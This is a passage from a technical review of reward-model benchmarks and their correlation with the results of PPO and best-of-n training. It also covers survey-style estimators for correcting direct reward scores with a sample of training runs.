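| Reward models included | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| All except the very worst | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| The 14 that were not deliberately bad | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| The nine in the first row above | 0.71 | −0.26 |

The benchmark's correlation of 0.72 with PPO depends almost entirely on one reward model that scores 6.1, far below guessing, and could be rejected without a training run. Among the 14 reward models that someone might consider using, a higher benchmark score went with a worse policy (a correlation of −0.72). This result should not be generalized, because the researchers chose these 14 partly to study mismatches, but it does show that the benchmark's usefulness depends heavily on which reward models are being compared.

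The cause of the lineage effect is unclear. In a separate test with 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers from the model they were built on. Training with a Llama-based reward model might therefore shift a Tulu policy towards Llama's style without improving its answers. Best-of-16 would be less affected, since all the candidates are Tulu's own answers. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The evidence for the effect also comes from one policy and three reward models with a different lineage. Training a Llama policy on the Tulu-based reward models would be a good check.

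Switching to a similar benchmark does not solve the problem. The researchers scored the same 17 reward models on the original RewardBench and two other benchmarks, and the Llama-based ones did well on all of them. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own base model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

### Matching the benchmark to the subject

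One response is to build benchmarks for narrower subjects. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CARB, which has 8,576 sets of four answers covering ten cultures, each in its own language. The questions cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms. The researchers produced correct answers by giving strong language models reference material about the right culture, and wrong answers by giving them material that did not match the question.

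They then trained policies on 17 reward models with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, and tested the policies on three sets of cultural questions. In a linear fit, CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results (r² > 0.6). Scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench, explained less than 10%.

This is good evidence that a benchmark should cover the subject the policy will face, but weaker evidence that CARB can distinguish between good reward models. Across all 17 PPO runs for RewardBench 2, r² is 0.51, but it falls almost to zero without the worst reward model. An r² above 0.6 could arise in the same way if a few of the 17 were very poor.

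### Judging the reasons as well as the verdict

Many newer reward models are language models that write their reasons before naming the better answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In the paper's example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and one reply is kind while the other is clinical. The reward model picks the kind reply, but only because that reply has bullet points. A policy trained on this reward could learn to write more bullet points instead of kinder replies.

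The fidelity score is the share of test pairs for which the reward model gives both the right verdict and the right reasons. Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference explanation for each pair, then checks whether the reward model's explanation identifies the same deciding factor. On 53 examples, its checks agreed well with human judgements (an F1 score of 0.90).

Two reward models show why this might matter. On pairs made from RewardBench 2, RRM-32B chose the right answer 88.5% of the time and Qwen3-14B 87.9%. These figures are higher than typical RewardBench 2 scores because pairs are easier than sets of four. Their fidelity scores were 56.0% and 70.2%, respectively. Lai and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy on each model. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained on Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained on RRM-32B got much worse.

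Across all the reward models used to train policies, fidelity correlated with the policy's results at between 0.92 and 0.96, depending on the benchmark. Ordinary accuracy correlated with them at between 0.22 and 0.38. However, the comparison covers only about seven reward models, and RRM-32B strongly influences the correlations. Readers can recalculate them without RRM-32B from the published averages for the other six.

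| Test pairs from | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, all | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still predicts better on all three benchmarks, but by a much smaller margin. Two of the six reward models were also trained to give reasons that match the references, and the better policies of each size came from them. Their extra training may have improved them in ways that fidelity only partly measures. In one case, fidelity fell but the policy did slightly better. Training Qwen3-14B to get only the verdict right lowered its fidelity on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, while the policy trained on it scored 59.4 instead of 59.1.

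The case of RRM-32B still matters because an engineer who relied on accuracy would have chosen it or had no preference. Checking the reasons a reward model gives is a sensible way to look for such failures, but it can't be done for the many reward models that output only a number.

### Preferences that differ between users

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tests reward models on preferences that differ from person to person. Each of its 2,830 questions comes from a different user, with a list of what that user wants from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers the list and another that avoids it. Human raters gave both answers high marks for accuracy and helpfulness, so general quality should not be enough to separate them. No reward model tested got more than 76% of the pairs right in any of the three subject areas.

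The researchers used six reward models to train a small, half-billion-parameter policy, and also tested each with best-of-16. They conclude that the benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. Their numbers do not support this. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two older sets of personal preferences had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14, but none of these correlations is statistically significant, because with six reward models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

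The individual results are no more encouraging. The reward model InternLM2 1.8B came last on the benchmark, with accuracy close to chance. Yet policies based on it ranked second of six under both methods, and its PPO policy performed almost as well as the top one. The confidence intervals Ma and colleagues report for each reward model's accuracy are narrow because each was tested on around a thousand pairs per subject, but more pairs cannot make up for having only six reward models to rank.

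The PPO training had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and two of the six trained policies performed worse on average than the untrained one. The PPO ranking may therefore depend partly on which runs happened to fail in this way.

### Tests by other groups

Each of these three papers reports that its own measure predicts best, based on reward models and tests that its own team chose. There does not yet seem to be an independent comparison, which would score one set of reward models on all the measures and then train a policy on each model.

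Outside tests of RewardBench 2 support the warning from its own PPO runs. In 2026, Shang and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench 2 accuracy and the gain in true reward from policy-gradient training. Accuracy on the prompts used for training predicted that gain much better. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that accuracy predicts PPO results less well when the prompts change. Lai and colleagues' correlation of 0.38 is also for RewardBench 2, but they used few reward models and a different test format.

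Many other benchmarks have not been checked against training results. *ToolRM* (2025) presents a benchmark for reward models that judge whether a language model called the right software tool. Across 11 reward models, benchmark scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with test results under best-of-32 sampling. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, relies on best-of-16 sampling and scores the chosen replies by their similarity to reference texts, a measure the paper describes as superficial. Such results support using the benchmarks to choose a reward model for best-of-n sampling, but given the RewardBench 2 findings, they are weak evidence about training.

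### Why best-of-n is easier to predict

Best-of-n uses a reward model in almost the same way as an accuracy test does. Both have it score a fixed set of answers to one prompt and use its scores to pick the best one, so only the order of the scores matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is optimal for best-of-n, for any policy and any n. No such guarantee holds for policy-gradient training, which also depends on how far apart the scores are.

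The answers also come from a policy that never changes, so the evaluator can test the reward model on the kind of text it will judge. Training makes the policy's answers less like that text, and adds variation through its random seed, its settings and the influence of prompts on each other.

Wen and colleagues provide direct evidence that distance from the starting policy matters. They repeated their PPO experiment with penalties of different strengths for moving away from that policy. The rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with a penalty of 0.1. However, the most accurate reward model produced one of the best policies less often as the penalty grew.

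### When best-of-n can stand in for training

An evaluator who lacks the resources to train a policy against every reward model can instead run best-of-n with each one and measure the true quality of the chosen answers. The policy has to generate the answers only once, because every reward model can score the same ones, but the number of scores grows with n. Wen and colleagues needed 35 million scores for ten reward models and 2,733 prompts at n = 1,280. At n = 16, they would have needed about 437,000.

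There is a theoretical reason to expect similar results from the two methods. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) notes that best-of-n and reinforcement learning with a penalty both reweight the outputs of the starting policy. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) states that, under some assumptions, best-of-n approaches the best policy that penalised training could find.

Best-of-n predicted PPO results well in one of these studies and badly in another. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, best-of-16 and PPO ranked the reward models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Best-of-16 was a far better predictor of PPO than the benchmark was, although this experiment too covered only six reward models. In the RewardBench 2 experiment, the correlation between best-of-16 and PPO results was −0.54 for the 14 reward models that were not deliberately bad. The Llama-based reward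 models did well in best-of-16 but produced poor policies when used for PPO. Best-of-n may therefore be unreliable for comparing reward models of different lineages.

The answers also have to differ enough in quality. If nearly all 16 are correct, every reward model will look good. It is best to generate the answers with the policy and prompts that training will use, and to check that a perfect choice would score clearly higher than a random one.

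Finally, best-of-n can reproduce only a limited amount of optimisation pressure. Its KL divergence from the starting policy grows very slowly with n:

| n | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 1,280 | 6.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 |
| 1,300,000,000 | 20 |

If training is short or has a strong penalty, the policy may stay within the range that best-of-n can cover with a practical n. If the policy moves further, best-of-n cannot show how the reward model will behave beyond that range. Even at the same KL divergence, behaviour may differ, because training can change the policy in ways that selection does not.

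How large n must be depends on the task. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a language model to write code that draws a described picture. Extrapolating from their results, the researchers estimated that an early version of the policy would need between a million and 100 million attempts per picture to match the gains later versions made through training. They contrast this with earlier work on maths problems, where 100 to 1,000 attempts were enough. A test with 16 answers might therefore cover much of what training does to a maths model, but it would reveal little about the drawings a policy learns to produce after 1,000 training steps.

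## Combining direct scores with a sample of training runs

An evaluator can score every goal directly but can train policies for only a few. Survey statisticians have a standard method for this situation. They measure something easy to collect for everyone and something harder to collect for a random sample, then use the sample to correct the easier measurements.

### A design for 200 goals

If one reward function has to serve 200 goals and the evaluator can do only 30 training runs, the evaluator can use direct scores to choose which goals to train on. Ma and colleagues used direct scores in a similar way to choose which racing rewards to train on.

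The evaluator first scores the reward directly on all 200 goals. The score should compare good and bad outcomes under the same goal, for example by counting how many pairs of episodes the reward puts in the right order. The evaluator then inspects the goals with the lowest scores. Some low scores come from a wrong label or an ambiguous instruction, which the evaluator can correct without training anything. If the reward itself has an obvious fault, it is better to repair it and score all 200 goals again before using any of the 30 runs.

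The evaluator then trains a policy for each of the 10 goals that still look worst and for each of 20 goals drawn at random from the other 190. Both lists should be final before the first run starts, because the sample is no longer random if the evaluator adds goals after seeing some failures.

### Correcting the direct scores

Let fᵢ be the success rate that the direct score predicts for goal i, and yᵢ the success rate of the policy trained for that goal. The difference estimator of the average success rate is

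(mean of f over all goals) + (mean of y − f over the random sample)

Suppose the predictions average 0.70 over the 190 ordinary goals. On the 20 sampled goals they average 0.74, but the trained policies' success rate is only 0.62. The estimate is then 0.70 + (0.62 − 0.74) = 0.58. This is lower than the 0.62 measured in the sample because, according to the direct scores, the sampled goals were slightly easier than average.

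The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, because a random sample shows on average how wrong they are. The predictions can therefore come from sources that would be unreliable alone. For example, a single training run of a goal-conditioned policy gives a success rate for each of the 200 goals. Results from an earlier version of the reward may also help.

The regression estimator adds a slope λ, which controls how much the predictions count:

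(mean of y in the sample) + λ · (mean of f over all goals − mean of f in the sample)

A slope of 1 gives the difference estimator, and a slope of 0 ignores the predictions. The best slope comes from an ordinary regression of y on f. f can then be on any scale, so the evaluator doesn't have to convert direct scores into success rates.

If r is the correlation between f and y across goals, the variance of the regression estimate is about

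(1 − r²) · (variance of y) / (number of sampled goals)

If direct scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the results of training runs, they leave 36% of the variance in those results unexplained. In the earlier example of goal sampling, 20 goals with one seed each gave a standard error of 0.08, and using these scores would reduce it to about 0.05. Without them, the evaluator would need 56 runs for the same precision.

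Variation between random seeds limits how closely a direct score can correlate with the results of single training runs. In that example, the standard deviation was 0.3 between goals and 0.2 between seeds, so even a perfect prediction of each goal's long-run average would have a correlation of only 0.83 with single-run results. A direct score that had a correlation of 0.8 with the long-run averages would have a correlation of 0.67 with single-run results, leaving 56% of their variance unexplained.

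*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) traces the difference estimator to survey research from 1976. Machine learning researchers call it prediction-powered inference, a name from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which notes the connection to survey sampling.

### When weak predictions do harm

Using a slope of 1 with weak predictions can be worse than ignoring the predictions. If f and y have the same spread, the differences y − f vary less than y only when r is above 0.5. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of question from a tenth of its answers. With predictions whose correlation with the results was 0.31, the typical error was 0.106 for the difference estimator, 0.082 for the plain sample mean and 0.080 for the regression estimator. A better predictor,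 the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, had a correlation of 0.61 and reduced the error to 0.074 with both the difference and regression estimators.

The regression estimator can also do worse than the sample mean in small samples, because the evaluator has to estimate the slope. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, the estimator beats the sample mean only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of sampled goals. The threshold is 0.24 for 20 goals and 0.35 for ten.

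They also found that confidence intervals tend to be too narrow when the same runs determine both the slope and the estimate. To correct this, they fit the slope on half the sample, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. With 20 goals, this raises the required correlation to 0.35. An evaluator with past results for a similar reward could instead fix the slope in advance.

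### Uses in AI evaluation

The following studies used the same estimators for similar problems, though none corrected a reward function's scores with training runs. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested how well a robot trained to pick up a tomato handled other objects. They tested it on 60 real objects at a time, simulated the same trials, and ran up to 700 more simulations with other objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Adding the simulations narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by about a quarter. The formula above suggests a reduction of about half. The reduction was probably smaller partly because they used a slope of 1 and intervals that are guaranteed to be valid in small samples.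 *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines real and simulated robot trials in the same way.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared machine translation systems using a few human scores and many automatic ones. The 95% intervals based only on a language model's scores were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Correcting them with human scores brought coverage close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human scores alone. Direct scores for 200 goals could mislead in the same way if no training runs were used to correct them. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites eight papers since 2024 that use these ideas to combine AI judges with human feedback.

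### Weighting the goals chosen on purpose

The ten suspicious goals are not a random sample, so they must not count as one. Suppose their policies succeed 0.10 of the time on average. A simple mean of all 30 runs would be (20 × 0.62 + 10 × 0.10)/30 = 0.45. But these goals are a third of the runs and only a twentieth of the 200 goals. The correct estimate weights each group by its share of the goals:

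0.95 × 0.58 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.56

The general rule is to divide each goal's residual by πᵢ, the probability that the evaluator would train on that goal:

(1/200) · [sum of f over all goals + sum of (yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ over the trained goals]

Here πᵢ is 1 for the suspicious goals and 20/190 for the others, so each ordinary run stands for 9.5 goals.

Kawano and colleagues show that omitting these weights biases the estimates. From a set of conversations that users had rated, they sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then analysed the whole sample as if it were random. The bias did not shrink as the sample grew, and the confidence intervals missed the true averages far too often. Corrected predictions have the same problem because the residuals come from the same biased sample.

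Evaluators can also vary the sampling probabilities more gradually. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) proposes sampling items in proportion to how uncertain each prediction is. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best probability is proportional to the prediction's typical error, up to a cutoff. Above the cutoff, the evaluator should always take the expensive measurement. Training on every suspicious goal is a simple version of this rule.

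A goal that looks safe but isn't can distort the estimate. If its probability of being sampled is 0.02, its weight is 50, and a residual of −0.8 on that one goal would lower the estimated average by 0.2. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores lead to noisy estimates and wide intervals. With only 20 or 30 runs, giving all the ordinary goals the same probability is safer.

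### Single goals and groups of goals

The corrected average is of little use for judging a particular goal that had no training run. If success rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 across goals and r is 0.8, a prediction for one goal is typically off by 0.3 × √0.36 = 0.18. An evaluator who needs assurance about a specific goal has to train a policy on it.

The average score for each group of goals needs its own correction. Suppose the direct score overestimates success by 0.1 on pushing goals and by 0.3 on grasping goals. If the groups are equally large, a shared correction subtracts 0.2 from both, which leaves pushing underestimated by 0.1 and grasping overestimated by 0.1. Mozer shows that more labelled data does not reduce this kind of error. The same applies to two candidate rewards, because the direct score may overestimate one more than the other.

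Separate corrections for each group are imprecise when each has only a few runs. Kawano and colleagues therefore move each group's estimate towards the value predicted from the other groups, more strongly when the group has little data. With their better predictor, this reduced the typical error from 0.074 to 0.059.

### Checking that a direct measure predicts training results

To find out whether a direct measure is any good at choosing between reward models, researchers usually train a policy on each of several models and correlate the policies' results with the direct scores. The correlation is very uncertain when there are few models. An approximate 95% interval comes from converting r to

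z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of reward models, and converting both ends back. The table shows the interval for an observed correlation of 0.6.

| Reward models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

Ten reward models are too few to tell whether a measure is useless or excellent at predicting training results. Trying many measures also makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. If someone tests 20 independent measures on ten reward models, and none of the measures is related to training results, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a correlation beyond ±0.63, which is significant at the usual 5% level. The evaluator should therefore confirm the winning measure on reward models that weren't used to choose it.

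The confidence interval formula assumes independent points, but the 90 combinations that Wen and colleagues compared came from only ten reward models. Their correlation of 0.64 for PPO would have an interval of 0.50 to 0.75 with 90 independent points, but 0.02 to 0.90 with ten. The real uncertainty is probably between these. One check is to leave out each reward model in turn, which removes 18 of the 90 combinations each time, and see how much the correlation changes.

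When results from several tasks are pooled, differences between the tasks can also produce a correlation. In this invented example, three versions of a reward model are each used to train a policy for each of two tasks.

| | Error on easy task | Success on easy task | Error on hard task | Success on hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.2 | 90% | 0.8 | 40% |
| Version 2 | 0.3 | 92% | 0.9 | 42% |
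| Version 3 | 0.4 | 91% | 1.0 | 41% |

Accuracy and success have a correlation of 0.96 over all six points, but within each task, the most accurate version trains the worst policy. The correlation of 0.83 that Lee and colleagues report also combines three tasks, so differences between the tasks may account for part of it. The evaluator can remove this effect by subtracting each task's average from both quantities before correlating them.

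The correlation between direct scores and training results depends on how much the reward models differ. Suppose it is 0.8 across a wide range of reward models, and the evaluator keeps only similar ones, whose direct scores have a quarter of the original spread. If the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation falls to 0.32. Including a few terrible reward models can therefore make a benchmark look very predictive. The evaluator should calculate the correlation over the range of reward models that someone would choose between.

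The same thing happens across test conditions. In another experiment, Badithela and colleagues placed objects at four starting positions, one of which was hard for the robot. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.59. Without the hard position, the correlation was −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped.

### Correlation across reward models and across goals

The regression estimator needs a correlation across goals for one reward function, but most published correlations are across reward models. The two can be completely different, as in this invented example with three rewards and three goals. Each cell gives the direct score and then the trained policy's success rate.

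| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0.9 / 0.75 | 0.8 / 0.90 | 0.7 / 0.75 | 0.8 / 0.8 |
| Reward B | 0.6 / 0.45 | 0.5 / 0.60 | 0.4 / 0.45 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Reward C | 0.3 / 0.15 | 0.2 / 0.30 | 0.1 / 0.15 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

The averages are perfectly correlated across rewards, so the direct score is ideal for choosing a reward. Within each reward, the correlation across goals is 0, so the score does not help predict which goals will fail or make the estimated average more precise.

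Real data show similar gaps. Kawano and colleagues used a language model to predict users' ratings of chatbot answers. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.40 for individual answers but 0.93 for the averages of 63 groups. Gao, Sicilia and Shi ranked automatic translation metrics by their correlations across systems and by how much human work the metrics saved, which depends on correlations across individual texts. The two rankings were very different.

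Even Wen and colleagues' results for each type of prompt are correlations across reward models. They show whether a reward model with higher accuracy on maths prompts trains a policy that gives better maths answers, but not whether a single reward model's policy does better on the types of prompt where that reward model is more accurate.

The evaluator can estimate the correlation across goals from the 20 random training runs. If the estimate is 0.8, the interval is 0.55 to 0.92, so the direct scores leave between 16% and 69% of the variance unexplained. The evaluator should exclude the suspicious goals from this calculation unless they are properly weighted, because extreme cases can inflate the correlation. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains how to use this correlation to plan the size of the next sample.

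### Finding the cause of a disagreement

For some goals, the learned reward will have a high direct score but the policy trained on it will fail. After repeating the run with another seed to rule out bad luck, the evaluator can train a control policy on the true reward, using the same algorithm, settings and budget. If nobody can write the true reward, human judgements of success can replace it. In Lee and colleagues' toy-monkey task, a policy trained on human rewards did far better than one trained on rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 for the same 6,000 steps, so the algorithm and budget were good enough and the problem was the model's reward.

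To find out whether the learned reward favours the wrong behaviour or is just hard to learn from, the evaluator can compute the return it gives to episodes from both policies, using the discount factor and episode length from training.

| Control policy | Policy with the higher learned return | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Not needed yet | The algorithm, the budget or the goal itself |
| Succeeds | The failed policy | The reward favours the wrong behaviour |
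| Succeeds | The control policy | The reward is hard to learn from |

In the hallway example, staying in the hallway had the higher return under the learned reward, so the problem was in the reward. The same comparison could have shown what was wrong with the learned reward for Breakout. If the control policy also fails, a human demonstration can replace it in the comparison.

The evaluator should also repeat the direct test on episodes from the failed policy, including some from early in its training. If the reward ordered 90% of the original pairs correctly but only 60% of the pairs from these episodes, the original test lacked the kind of behaviour that training produced. The evaluator can add the new episodes to the test and score the other goals again, since the same fault may affect them. If accuracy is still 90%, the policy may have failed because of something that pairwise accuracy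 doesn't measure, such as tiny differences between scores or small errors that add up over a long episode.

The opposite case is a goal with a low direct score whose policy succeeds. If that policy trained alongside the reward or shared a network with other goals, the evaluator should freeze the reward and train a new policy from scratch for that goal alone. If the new policy also succeeds, the reward's errors may be harmless in this environment. Testing the reward on the new policy's episodes shows whether the reward is accurate on the behaviour that matters here, and training in a changed environment can show whether its errors would matter elsewhere.
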